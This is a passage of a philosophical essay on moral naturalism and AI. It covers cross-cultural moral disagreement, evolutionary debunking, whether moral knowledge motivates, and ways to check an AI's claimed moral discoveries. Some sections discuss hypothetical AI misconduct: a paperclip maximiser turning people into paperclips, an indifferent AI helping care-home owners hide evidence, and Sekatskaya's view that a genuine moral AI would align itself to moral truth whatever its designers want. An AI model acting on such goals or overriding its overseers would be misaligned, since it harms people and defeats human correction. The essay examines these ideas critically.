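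There may also be an underlying factual disagreement. A southerner might believe that a man who lets an insult pass will soon face something worse. That was probably true of a herdsman with no sheriff nearby, and an AI with crime records could find out whether it is still true. Doris and his co-authors answer that some southerners might choose honour even if it led to more violence. *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) criticises the theory that norms of honour exist to deter attackers. If honour matters to people for some other reason, evidence about deterrence would change fewer minds.

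Fitzpatrick's own objection is that most moral judgments are quick intuitions, shaped by norms people absorbed without thinking about them. An employer's letter shows what he thinks now, but it is little evidence of what he would think after comparing that judgment with his other beliefs. Fitzpatrick is right, but his objection doesn't settle whether the employer would end up agreeing with a northerner.

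Doris and Plakias also cite an unpublished study that tests Boyd's claim more directly, because the researchers asked about the facts as well. They told Chinese and American students about a town whose officials frame an innocent man to prevent a deadly riot. The American students tended to condemn the officials, while the Chinese students tended to approve. Both groups gave similar answers to factual questions, such as whether the innocent man and the victims of a riot would suffer. Fitzpatrick points out that both groups seemed to value individual liberty and public peace but weighed them differently. That is still awkward for Boyd, who expects people who weigh goods differently to reach the same verdict in most ordinary cases.

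Linda Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Mayan people in Mexico judged it no worse to cause a harm than to let the same harm happen, while Mayan people in a nearby town and Western internet users thought it considerably worse. If these groups hold different moral principles, more facts about particular harms won't remove the difference.

### Whether reflection would bring agreement

These disputes leave at least three hypotheses. Boyd expects that sharing the facts would bring people close to agreement on ordinary moral questions. Brink thinks that they would also need to reflect systematically. Doris and Plakias expect many differences to survive both. Suppose that researchers ask people from two cultures about 100 cases, and their majority verdicts differ on 30 of them. The hypotheses then predict something like this:

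| Cases on which the two cultures still differ | Boyd | Brink | Doris and Plakias |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| After both have the same facts | 3 | 20 | 25 |
| After months of reflection | 2 | 4 | 22 |

The two groups would have to reflect separately, because people who spend months together may agree just to get along. Fitzpatrick makes a similar point about globalisation. If one culture displaces the others, moral opinion will become more uniform, but not because anyone has found the truth.

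Nobody knows which column is closest. Leiter thinks philosophers are the best available evidence, since they are trained to reflect and they know each other's arguments, yet they still divide into utilitarians and Kantians. But philosophers can also advance their careers by disagreeing. At the other extreme, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites psychological and anthropological evidence that people everywhere value fairness, loyalty and helping others. Some realists infer that people in moral disputes share underlying values. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023) rejects this inference. People can share values and still weigh them very differently.

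It is also hard to say when someone has reflected well enough. Some philosophers think a person who judges while angry is judging badly, and others think anger can help her notice an injustice. The encyclopedia's entry on disagreement calls any confident estimate premature until philosophers settle such questions.

AI could make the experiment much easier to run. Researchers could train several models on different moral traditions, give them all the same evidence, and let each one reason without a time limit. They could repeat this a thousand times, which nobody could do with people. Existing tests of how reasoning affects models' biases, such as those by Huang and by Lee and colleagues, don't show what happens when models start from different principles.

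Models might agree only because they share training text, so their disagreement would be more informative than their agreement. If models with all the facts and no detectable errors of reasoning still gave different verdicts on 22 cases, Boyd would have to find a mistake by one of the models or accept that those cases had no answer.

### Street's dilemma

Agreement would be less reassuring if everyone shared the same bias. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin suggested that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. These women might agree with each other completely. Sharon Street develops the worry in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), roughly as follows:

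1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. For example, nearly everyone thinks they should look after their own children.
2. A realist must hold either that this influence had nothing to do with the moral truth or that it led people towards it.
3. If it had nothing to do with the truth, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our moral beliefs were mostly true. Reflection wouldn't help, because we would be correcting bad beliefs with other bad beliefs.
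4. If it led people towards the truth, the realist has to explain how. The obvious explanation is that our ancestors survived because they could recognise moral truths. But there is a simpler one, which is that people who looked after their children left more descendants, whether or not they ought to have looked after them.
5. So the realist must accept either that we know hardly anything about morality or a poor scientific explanation of our moral beliefs.

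Harman asked whether we need moral facts to explain moral beliefs. Street asks why we should expect moral beliefs shaped by evolution to be true, and concludes that what is valuable depends on our attitudes.

David Copp replied for the naturalists in 2008. On his theory, moral truths depend on which rules would best enable a society to meet its needs, including peace and cooperation. Groups whose members helped each other and kept the peace tended to do well, so natural selection favoured attitudes that fitted such rules fairly closely. On Copp's theory this match is no coincidence, because what made the attitudes useful is close to what makes them true, even though selection didn't favour them for being true. Reflection can then correct the remaining errors. Boyd could say something similar about our ability to recognise human needs.

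This shows that a naturalist can accept evolution without becoming a sceptic about morality. Street answered that Copp gets the match only by assuming that his theory of morality is correct, and that people find such a theory plausible because of moral judgments that evolution has shaped. Copp might reply that we also rely on our eyes to find out that eyes are reliable. But we can detect errors in our eyesight, as when a stick that looks bent in water feels straight. It is less obvious how the hive-bee women could discover their mistake, because killing their brothers might be what their society needed.

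### An AI that did not evolve

The problem also applies to a language model, because it learned its moral views from people. It has no children, and no ancestors that survived by looking after theirs, but it may still output that parents should put their own children first. That output is no better as evidence than the human views the model learned from.

Training adds its own selection process, because developers keep the versions of a model whose answers raters prefer. Street's question about selection for survival then also applies to selection for approval. The realist has a better answer here, since a rater, unlike natural selection, can prefer an answer because she thinks it is true. But her judgment is also a product of evolution and upbringing.

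An AI that had never learned from human moral writing would avoid this inheritance, but like Campolo's "Scientist AI", it would have no moral beliefs to start from. Developers could give it Copp's theory instead. It could then work out, without any loyalty or suspicion of its own, whether a tendency such as distrust of strangers still helps societies meet their needs. If Copp is right, this could correct many human errors, but the AI would have taken his theory on trust from people.

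A more modest use would be to estimate how far evolution explains each of our moral beliefs. Evolution easily explains why we favour relatives, but it explains less well why we care about strangers on another continent, so perhaps we should trust our concern for strangers more. But a belief that evolution doesn't explain can have another bad source, such as propaganda, and a belief that evolution explains can still be true. Evolution probably explains why we think a crying baby's pain matters, and an AI that gave up that belief for this reason would be a worse judge of right and wrong.

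## Whether knowing the moral facts gives an AI, or us, reason to act

Suppose an AI finds out which natural property wrongness is and can tell us which of our practices have it. Someone could accept the finding and still ask why she should care. Critics of naturalism think this shows that the view leaves out the most important thing about morality, which is that it gives us reason to act. The AI might also not be motivated to act on its own discovery, which matters to anyone who expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to be a good one.

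### Parfit's burning hotel

Suppose you are in a burning hotel and will die unless you jump. Your life is worth living, so you ought to jump. Jumping would also do most to fulfil the desires you would now have if you were fully informed. Some naturalists hold that these two facts are the same. Derek Parfit's normativity objection to naturalism, in *On What Matters* (2011), is that they are not, because facts about what we have reason to do differ in kind from psychological and causal facts.

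A naturalist will answer that water turned out to be H2O even though "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning. Parfit's reply, which Hung quotes in *Controversies on Cornell Realism*, is that before anyone knew what heat was, the concept of heat left several possibilities open, including the motion of molecules, but ruled out others. Heat "could not have turned out to be a cabbage, or a king". Parfit thought the concept of a reason rules out every natural fact in the same way.

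David Copp replied in 2012 that Parfit's cabbage comparison doesn't show that rightness can't be natural. This seems right, since Parfit has to show that the concept of a reason excludes natural facts, and the comparison only illustrates what it would be like for a concept to do so. Copp also points out that natural facts give people reasons all the time. If your food is poisoned, that may be a reason not to eat it. This second point is less effective, because Parfit can agree that the poison gives you a reason. He denies only that a chemist or psychologist could discover the further fact that the poison *is* a reason.

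### Reasons that come from desires

Mark Schroeder accepts that moral facts are about reasons and argues that reasons are natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument has two steps. He first analyses every other normative idea in terms of reasons, so that "you ought to jump" means roughly that your reasons favour jumping. He then proposes that a person has a reason to do something if and only if it would help to satisfy one of her desires. If Ines wants to hear her friend sing tonight and only the six o'clock train will get her there, she has a reason to catch it. Anyone who knows what Ines wants and has a timetable can discover that she has this reason.

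Schroeder offers the second step as a discovery, not a definition, so we wouldn't find desires in the meaning of the word "reason" however long we thought about it. That helps him explain why the natural and the normative strike people as "just too different", as David Enoch puts it. Enoch replies that we would also find no connection in meaning if the two really were different. Both explanations fit the feeling, so it doesn't favour either side.

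Schroeder's proposal has a cost, though. If Ines had no desire that kindness would help to satisfy, she would have no reason to be kind. To show that everyone has reason to be moral, Schroeder needs to find moral reasons that any set of desires would supply. That is hard enough for human beings, who mostly want company and respect, and it would be harder for a machine that wanted only to win at chess. (Foot avoids the problem for humans by counting action on moral reasons as part of being practically rational.)

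### Morality without a guarantee

On Railton's account, moral facts typically give people reasons to act, but not always. An act is right if it serves people's interests well, counting everyone's equally, and a person who doesn't care about that standard might have no reason to meet it. Ordinary speakers may well assume that moral requirements give everyone reasons, but Railton thinks we should drop that assumption and keep the rest of what we mean by moral terms, which makes his definition a reforming one.

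Richard Joyce objects that we can't drop the assumption that moral facts give everyone a reason to act, because it is part of what we mean by a moral fact. If nothing gives everyone such a reason, he thinks we should conclude that there are no moral facts. On his view, a naturalist who drops the assumption has changed the subject, like somebody who proves that a house has ghosts by defining a ghost as a cold draught.

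Reformers doubt that our concepts contain assumptions we can never drop. "Atom" once meant something indivisible, and physicists kept the word after they split one. They add that most people have reason to care about morality, and that strong psychological and social forces lead them to care, so moral facts are normative enough for practical purposes.

For human beings that is a fairly good answer. Most of us feel some sympathy, need other people's help and dislike being shunned. But the answer depends on these feelings and needs, and an AI might have none of them. A developer who relied on Railton's definition could say that cruelty is wrong whoever commits it, but not that an AI would have any reason to avoid it.

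### The amoralist

Having a reason is different from having a motive, since people sometimes aren't motivated to do what they have reason to do. Internalists about moral motivation hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is necessarily motivated, at least a little, to do it. Externalists hold that the motivation comes from something else, usually a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) compares moral judgment with the belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection, which moves you to take the drug only if you also think you have the infection and want to be rid of it.

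Internalism causes trouble for realists because it can serve as a premise in an argument that goes back to Hume:

1. A belief can't motivate anyone without the help of a desire.
2. Moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them.
3. So moral judgments aren't beliefs, and can't be beliefs about moral facts.

Some realists reject the first premise. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* reports that it is more common to reject the second, usually by pointing to the amoralist, a person who makes moral judgments but is not suitably motivated by them.

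David Brink made the amoralist central to his defence of Cornell realism. A lawyer who helps a company cheat its pensioners might be able to explain exactly why this is wrong, and classify new cases better than his colleagues do, yet feel no reluctance at all. Brink thinks such a person is possible and can fairly ask why he should be moral. Most of us aren't like the lawyer because sympathy is a deep and common human trait. Brink thinks this makes moral motivation widespread and predictable, but not necessary.

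Internalists can say that the lawyer doesn't really judge the fraud to be wrong, and means only that other people would call it wrong. Or they can adopt Michael Smith's weaker claim that a rational person who judges an act right is motivated to do it, other things being equal. Shankar, in *Moral Motivation and the Externalist Challenge*, defends Smith by distinguishing having a motivation from acting on it. She argues that the amoralist story might explain a failure to act, but not a complete lack of motivation. Her account describes many dishonest lawyers well, but it doesn't show that Brink's lawyer, who feels nothing, is impossible.

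Most Cornell realists are externalists, which suits their comparison of goodness with health. Knowing which dose of a drug would kill is as useful to a poisoner as to a doctor. On this view, an AI could be an excellent moral inquirer yet indifferent to everything it found. It might identify every care home that wrongs its residents, and be equally ready to help the inspectors or to help the owners hide the evidence.

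An internalist would deny that such an AI judges anything to be wrong. Accepting this would change how we describe the AI, but not how accurate its list of care homes is or how dangerous its willingness to help the owners is. An indifferent AI might still be a good adviser, because the inspectors need it to report truthfully and can supply the concern for the residents themselves. It would be more dangerous if they let it act on its own.

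Copp, a naturalist himself, objected in a 1991 review that Brink's approach can't explain why moral judgments are normative at all. Brink can explain why most people act on these judgments, but, as Parfit would also say, that is only a fact about most people.

### Whether a superintelligence would become good

People who worry about advanced AI often rely on the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. The standard illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that turns the whole world, including us, into paperclips. In 2021 Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that this story is confused. A superintelligence is supposed to be far better than people at nearly everything, so in their view it would also be far better at ethics, and would surely realise that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong and change its goal.

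Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that this good outcome depends on three conditions. The last column of the table gives the answers that Boyd and Brink's views suggest.

| Condition | What has to be true | A Cornell realist's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | There is an objectively true morality | Yes |
| Knowability | Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is | Only with the right data and roughly true moral beliefs to start from |
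| Motivation | Any such agent that learns it will act on it | No |

Häggström calls the third condition internalism, but it is much stronger than the internalism that Brink rejects. Ordinary internalists say that a moral judgment brings some motivation, which greed or fear can outweigh. Häggström's condition requires the AI to do what is right. It resembles a view that J. L. Mackie found in Plato, whose philosopher-kings can safely hold unchecked power because anyone who knows the Good will pursue it, whatever else they want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that grasping what morality requires produces motivation that overrides everything else. So even if Brink is wrong about the amoralist, the third condition is probably false.

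Häggström also explains why an AI might keep a bad goal after thinking hard about it. Suppose the paperclip maker wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Häggström admits that this argument is slightly circular. It assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind, which would be false if all three conditions held.

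The argument also applies best to an AI with a single goal. People have many aims, and sometimes give one up because it conflicts with others. Häggström suggests that this flexibility may come from confusion about what we want. But an AI trained on human writing might have a similar mixture of aims, and reflection could change the AI a good deal. Whether it changed for the better would depend partly on which aims it started with.

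He is sceptical about the three conditions, but he thinks we should give them some probability, which lowers the risk from AI without removing it. Even if they hold, we might not like the result. Nick Bostrom points out that if the true morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence that obeyed it would have strong reason to replace us with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

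Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more hopeful about what would follow from moral realism. She thinks there is a decent chance that a human, an AI and an alien would agree about objective moral truths, just as they reach the same result when they prove the same theorem. If a future AI is a genuine moral agent, she argues, it will voluntarily align itself with those truths, whatever its designers want. It would then depart from our values only where they are mistaken.

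But she also says that recognising an obligation doesn't force anyone to fulfil it, and that a free agent must be able to do wrong. This is plausible, but it undermines her prediction, because an AI that is free to do wrong might do so even where our values are correct. She could be using "genuine moral agent" to mean an AI that acts on the obligations it recognises. Her claim would then be true, but we would need some reason to expect AI systems to be like that.

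Her criteria for agency don't provide one. They require an AI to be only weakly responsive to reasons, which means that in at least some other situation it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. A burglar meets this requirement if he would have called off the burglary on seeing a police car outside the house.

Sekatskaya has a better argument about whether an AI would keep good values it already had. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies. We would refuse to take it, even for a large reward, because we care about babies now. An AI that wholeheartedly cared about people might likewise refuse to delete that concern, even if it could run more efficiently without it.

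Häggström attributes the same reasoning to the paperclip maker, which would refuse a pill that made it care about people. In both cases an agent uses its present values to judge a change to those values. If the reasoning is sound, it gives some hope that a good AI would stay good, but no reason to think that a bad or indifferent AI would become good by learning moral facts.

### What people expect of an intelligent machine

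Many people seem to expect intelligence to bring morality with it. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In the five main studies, British participants read about either an imaginary AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom.

In one of these studies, with 739 people, some participants rated how moral an agent of very low intelligence was, then rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent. The agent was either an AI or Tom, whose breakthrough was a pill. Participants rated the agent as more moral after the change, and the increase was 0.89 points larger for the AI than for Tom on a seven-point scale.

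They might have meant only that a cleverer agent understands morality better. So Myers and Everett ran further studies that defined intelligence as skill at achieving one's goals, whatever those are. They asked separately about moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining judgments) and moral motivation (concern to avoid harm, willingness to help, and fairness). In the last study, they asked 365 people directly how much the boost in intelligence would change each trait. The table gives the average expected change divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect and 0.2 a small one.

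| Expected increase in | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

So participants expected the AI to know more about morality and also to care more about it, though externalists say that caring doesn't follow from knowing. But in this study participants also expected it to become more dangerous. In two of the other main studies, the AI's intelligence made no difference to how dangerous people thought it was, and in another, the boost in intelligence made it seem very slightly less dangerous.

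The measure of motivation may overstate how much people think the AI cares. One of its three questions asked how fair the agent was, including whether it was unbiased and impartial, and someone could call a machine impartial without thinking it cares about anything. Myers and Everett also suggest that some participants may have assumed that developers would make sure the AI behaved well. Finally, participants rated a short description, not a system they had used.

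The expectation also has some basis, since Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI systems currently match human moral judgments better. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and worry that people who credit intelligence instead will see less need to pay for that training.

### "Why should I stop?"

People can be indifferent to moral facts too. Suppose Paul runs an agency that finds farm work for migrants. He charges them such a large fee that they spend years in debt to him and can't afford to leave. An AI shows that this damages their health, separates them from their families and takes away their control over their own lives, for very little benefit to anyone but Paul. On the naturalist's theory, a practice with these effects is wrong. Paul accepts every finding but still asks why he should stop.

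If the theory is right and he wants to know whether morality requires him to stop, the AI has already answered him. But he probably wants a reason he would recognise as his own.

The AI could look for a reason in Paul's desires. Perhaps he wants his daughter's respect, and she has found out how he makes his money. Perhaps he dreads a police investigation, and if he were fully informed he would prefer to run an honest business without that fear. An AI that knew him well might find several such reasons that he had missed. But they would depend on his circumstances, and would disappear if his scheme were better hidden and his daughter less observant. They also have little to do with what the practice does to the workers, which is what makes it wrong.

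The AI could instead tell Paul more about the workers, whom he may have known only as names in a ledger. If he has the ordinary human sympathy that Brink relies on, reading their letters home might change what he wants. This needn't be manipulation if the letters are genuine, because he would be learning what his fees do to people. But if he read every letter and felt nothing, a naturalist like Brink or Railton couldn't say that he had misunderstood the facts.

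Parfit would tell Paul that, whatever he wants, he has a reason to stop, and that this is simply true. Railton can't give Paul this direct answer to his question, but it may not achieve much more in practice. Paul could doubt that he has such a reason, and no observation would prove him wrong. Or he could accept that he has one and not care about that either.

A naturalist who admits that Paul may have no reason to stop can still say that what he does is wrong. Everyone who cares about the workers has a reason to stop him, and the AI's findings would help a labour inspector prove the case. A fine larger than the fees would give Paul himself a reason to stop.

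## Checking an AI's claimed moral discovery

Paul believed what the AI told him about his workers and asked only why he should care. Most people would first ask whether the AI was right, especially if it made a claim that hardly anyone believes. Suppose an AI with an excellent record in science concludes that insect farming is gravely wrong. Companies raise crickets, mealworms and fly larvae for food and animal feed, and few people object. The AI may have discovered a moral fact or made a mistake, and we would need a way to tell which.

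### Weather forecasters and telescopes

We can check whether a weather app is reliable without knowing any meteorology. If it forecasts rain in the next half hour, we can go outside and see. The Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath gives this example in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. She adds that we can judge a cobbler by his shoes and a guide by whether we get lost.

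She sees no check this simple in ethics. The utilitarian Peter Singer and the Kantian Christine Korsgaard reach different answers, and we have to use our own moral judgment to decide which of them is more reliable. Pierson points out that somebody with terrible moral judgment will therefore probably choose advisers who share his mistakes, whereas somebody with a terrible sense of direction can still identify a good guide.

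McGrath separates two ways of relying on other people. If a vet tells us what happens on a farm and we conclude that the farm is cruel, we are relying on what she knows about animals. In pure moral deference, we already have all the non-moral facts and adopt someone's moral view because we think her judgment is better than ours. McGrath imagines a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but is a vegetarian because his wife told him it's immoral. This seems odd, though it wouldn't be odd for him to turn left because she told him to and has a better sense of direction.

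In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath treats the oddness of moral deference as a problem for realists. If there are moral facts, some people should be better than others at finding them, and deferring to those people should be no stranger than deferring to a geographer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems odd because we usually regard the other person as no better placed than we are. If so, it may be reasonable to defer to an AI that is clearly better placed, but we would have to establish that it is.

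Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, raised a similar problem about intuitions. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his critics could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. The proper reply was to calibrate the telescope by pointing it at something of known size and shape and seeing what distortions it introduced. Cummins argues that we can't calibrate philosophical intuitions because we have no other access to whatever they are supposed to detect. He adds that experts' intuitions need calibrating too, and that cases on which everyone already agrees don't test them. A complete theory of the subject would let us check intuitions, but anyone who had one would no longer need them.

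Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, replies that this standard would rule out eyesight too. An eye specialist uses her own eyes to test yours with a chart, and whoever tested hers did the same. This is a good reply to the demand for a check that needs no checking itself. Ethics still seems worse off, because we can compare what we see with what we touch and hear. Irikefe quotes Brian Weatherson's remark that it is hard to see how we could divide intuitions into kinds that can be checked against each other in this way.

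Irikefe also quotes Edouard Machery, who observes that Galileo's case was less straightforward than Cummins suggests. Users had calibrated the telescope on earthly objects such as towers, but Galileo's opponents could say that it might behave differently when pointed at the sky. The same objection will apply to an AI that answers easy moral questions correctly and then makes moral claims about insects. Later instruments, and eventually astronauts, confirmed that the Moon has mountains, but nobody can directly observe how much a cricket's pain matters.

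### What a formal proof can check

Nobody can observe a mathematical fact directly either, but in 2026 people can check many of the mathematical results that AI systems produce. An AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This check doesn't depend on how the AI found the proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, and not every result comes with a formal proof.

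An AI could write a moral argument in the same style:

1. It is gravely wrong to cause an enormous amount of suffering for a small benefit.
2. Insect farming causes an enormous amount of suffering for a small benefit.
3. So insect farming is gravely wrong.

A proof checker would accept this argument, but it would also accept an argument that insect farming is harmless if one of the premises was that insects' suffering doesn't matter. Mathematicians mostly agree on their axioms, whereas people who disagree about insect farming disagree about the premises.

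### The parts of the claim

The second premise combines several claims, and some are much easier to check than others. Inspectors can estimate how many insects farms kill. They can also measure the crowding and temperature in the trays, and how long the insects take to die.

It is harder to find out whether insects are sentient, meaning that they have experiences that feel good or bad. Researchers can test whether an injured cricket tends its wound, whether it will cross a hot surface to reach food but give up if the surface gets hotter, and whether a painkiller changes its behaviour. If it passes all three tests, that is some evidence of pain. But an engineer could build a robot that behaved the same way, so researchers also need a theory of which behaviour indicates feeling, and they can't check that theory by asking insects what they feel.

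The AI must also say how much insect suffering counts. That depends partly on how intense the suffering is, which is a natural fact even if nobody knows how to measure it. It also depends on whether pain in an insect matters as much as equally intense pain in a person.

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose farms kill 1 trillion insects a year, there is a 30% chance that insects can suffer, and if they can, each suffers for an hour. The expected suffering is then 300 billion hours a year.

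| Value of an hour of insect suffering, compared with an hour of human suffering | Equivalent human suffering each year |
|---|---|
| One-thousandth | 300 million hours |
| One-millionth | 300,000 hours |
| Nothing | None |

The first row is like 34,000 people suffering continuously for a year, and the second is like 34 people doing so. If new research raised the chance of sentience from 30% to 60%, each total would double, whereas moving from the second row to the first multiplies the total by a thousand. An AI could therefore be right about everything the inspectors can measure and still badly misjudge whether insect farming is a grave wrong.

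### A good record on other questions

If we can't check the AI's answer about how much insects count, we might check how well the AI reasons. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog describes Carl Shulman's plan for doing this. Developers would build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways. One might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to general principles, and a third might put a theory's simplicity ahead of fitting every piece of data. The developers would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the one that did best about ethics.

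An AI that won this competition would be good at weighing evidence, and we would have reason to trust it about whether crickets feel pain. But two of the AIs could reason identically except that one starts out believing that pain matters equally in every species, and the other that it matters less in simpler minds. Since neither belief affects a weather forecast or a proof, the two AIs would get the same score but disagree about insect farming.

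Bentham's Bulldog accepts that ethics may require the right starting intuitions, and that reasoning well about questions with checkable answers may differ from reasoning well about other questions. He hopes that training a superintelligence would also remove common biases, such as our failure to grasp large numbers. Removing that bias would help it grasp the scale of a trillion insects, but wouldn't show how much each insect matters morally.

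A commenter at Forethought, which published the essay, asks why we should rely only on the AI's record when we can also ask whether its standards of reasoning are plausible in themselves. Another comment suggests testing the AI on moral questions whose answers we are confident about. This test would catch an AI that saw nothing wrong with torturing dogs. But an AI could pass and still be wrong about insects, just as a telescope that was accurate for towers might not have been accurate for the Moon.

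### Each generation judging the next

In another plan from the same essay, human philosophers grade AIs on their reasoning, and developers use the grades to produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than the philosophers are. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. In a separate essay, Bentham's Bulldog also suggests surveying professional philosophers about whether AIs have become better at philosophy than the best humans.

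The plan depends on people, and later AIs, being able to recognise philosophy better than their own. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they often can, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's work is very good than to write anything like it. A commenter thinks this is far from obvious. Chess players can recognise a stronger player by losing to them, even if they can't follow that player's plans, but a philosopher who loses an argument may just have met a cleverer debater.

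The judges are supposed to grade skill, not agreement with the conclusions. That is sensible, but skill may not be enough. Singer once proposed that a moral expert is someone who reasons logically, understands moral concepts, knows the main theories, is well informed and has time to think. McGrath answers that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would qualify, and that philosophy professors meet these criteria "to the nth degree" and still disagree. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian.

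A small bias could also grow from one generation of AIs to the next. Suppose the first judges are 1.2 times as likely to pass an AI that favours very simple moral theories as an equally skilled one that doesn't. If both kinds start in equal numbers and every generation inherits the bias, the AIs that favour simple theories will outnumber the others by about six to one after ten rounds. The last AI might then conclude that pain matters equally in every species because that principle is so simple, and its judges would admire the argument because they share the bias.

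Researchers could catch some failures by hiding known fallacies in the work and seeing whether the judges find them. This would test whether the judges notice bad reasoning, but not whether they share a mistaken premise.

### When several AIs agree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests comparing different AIs and trusting them most where they agree. But models often share training text, and if they also share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

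Suppose we start with odds of 1 to 10 that insect farming is a grave wrong, which is a probability of about 9%. We ask five AIs whether it is. Each has a 70% chance of saying yes if insect farming is a grave wrong, and a 30% chance of saying yes if it isn't. One AI's "yes" therefore multiplies the odds by 70/30, or about 2.33.

If the AIs' errors are independent, we can multiply the odds by 2.33 for each AI. Five AIs multiply the odds by about 69, so odds of 1 to 10 become about 7 to 1, a probability of 87%. But if all five share one source of error, they are right or wrong together, and the last four add no evidence beyond the first. The odds then rise only to about 0.23 to 1, a probability of 19%.

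These figures assume we know how often the AIs are right about questions like this one, which Cummins thinks we can't find out. The table shows how the same starting odds change if all five answer "yes" but we were wrong about their accuracy.

| How often each AI is right | Odds if errors are independent | Odds if all five share one source of error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.9 to 1 | 0.23 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
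| 40% | 0.013 to 1 | 0.067 to 1 |

If the AIs are only as accurate as a coin flip, their agreement is no evidence either way. If they are less accurate than that, their agreement is evidence against the claim, and the evidence is stronger when their judgments are independent.

Most human writing treats insects as pests or ignores them. A model that picked up this attitude would tend to say that insect farming is harmless, so it would be more surprising, and better evidence, if five models said it was harmful. But much of the writing on whether insects matter morally probably comes from people who already suspect that they do. If all five models learned their arguments from those writers, their agreement might only reflect the opinion of one small group.

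To find out, developers could remove that literature from one model's training text and see whether it still reached the same conclusion. They could also check whether the models give the same reasons. Agreement among five models is weaker evidence if they all repeat one argument than if they reach the conclusion in different ways.

### Models that have read only old texts

Developers could also test an AI's method of moral reasoning against history. They could take a model trained only on old texts, like the one in the example about babies' pain, ask it which accepted practices of the time were wrong, and compare its answers with what people later condemned. If its method identified wrongs that were accepted in 1913, we would have some reason to listen when an AI using the same method condemns something we accept now.

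People already argue this way about philosophers. McGrath mentions that Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on animals and John Stuart Mill on women. When Pierson asks whether such a record supports what utilitarians say today about the importance of future people, McGrath grants that it does, but adds that we would also have to look at the records of Kantians and others.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a version of the test for AI. They trained 18 models on historical texts dating from 1221 to 2022, with a small and a large model for each of nine centuries. They measured each model's values with 5,104 questions. In one task, an algorithm learns from the preferences of one century after another, and its score depends on how close the resulting model's values are to those of later centuries. The simplest way of extrapolating from past changes never got the best score.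 Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory.

Their models have a more basic weakness because they all began as Llama 3, a modern model whose training data covered the abolition of slavery. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) cites an argument by Underwood and colleagues that prompting and fine-tuning a modern model do not remove such anachronisms. A model that appears to predict a moral change may therefore be reproducing what it learned from modern text. Qiu and colleagues also found that their models had only a limited ability to reflect the values of their centuries.

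Newer historical models avoid this because they are trained from scratch. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters only on texts from before 1913. They used a list of 2,344 events to test its knowledge of history and whether that knowledge stopped at the cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish texts from before 1918, and describes another family, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* takes a similar approach with classical Chinese. These models are small and trained on little text by current standards, so their failures would be weak evidence about a stronger AI.

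As with Bentham's principle, agreement with later opinion wouldn't show that even a perfect historical model was right. Qiu and colleagues deliberately make no assumption about which direction is progress, so their score rewards a model for moving towards whatever people came to believe. *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* (Zgliczyński-Cuber, 2025) similarly suggests that the ability to predict how moral judgments will change could help distinguish a real moral pattern from a statistical accident. But in 1907 Indiana passed a law requiring the sterilisation of people it considered unfit, and many other American states followed. A model trained on texts up to 1900 and scored against the laws of 1925 would have received a higher score for approving of compulsory sterilisation.

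We could count only the changes we are confident were improvements, but then we would be testing the model against our own moral judgment. We would also have to count false alarms, or a model could pass by labelling every practice wrong. Suppose people in 1913 accepted 100 practices, and we now condemn ten of them. A model that labelled 40 of the practices wrong, including nine of the ten, would have found nearly all the wrongs we recognise, but the other 31 labels would look mistaken.

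Some of those 31 apparent mistakes might be discoveries. Silk producers commonly kill silkworms in their cocoons with steam or hot water, as they did in 1913. If a historical model condemned this practice, we would mark its answer wrong, although it would be correct by the standards of the AI that condemns insect farming.

### Effects on society

McGrath thinks we get some feedback about ethics. Unrest, for example, is some evidence that a society is unjust, as Railton also argues. An AI could use its moral theory to predict effects of this kind, and we could check whether they happened.

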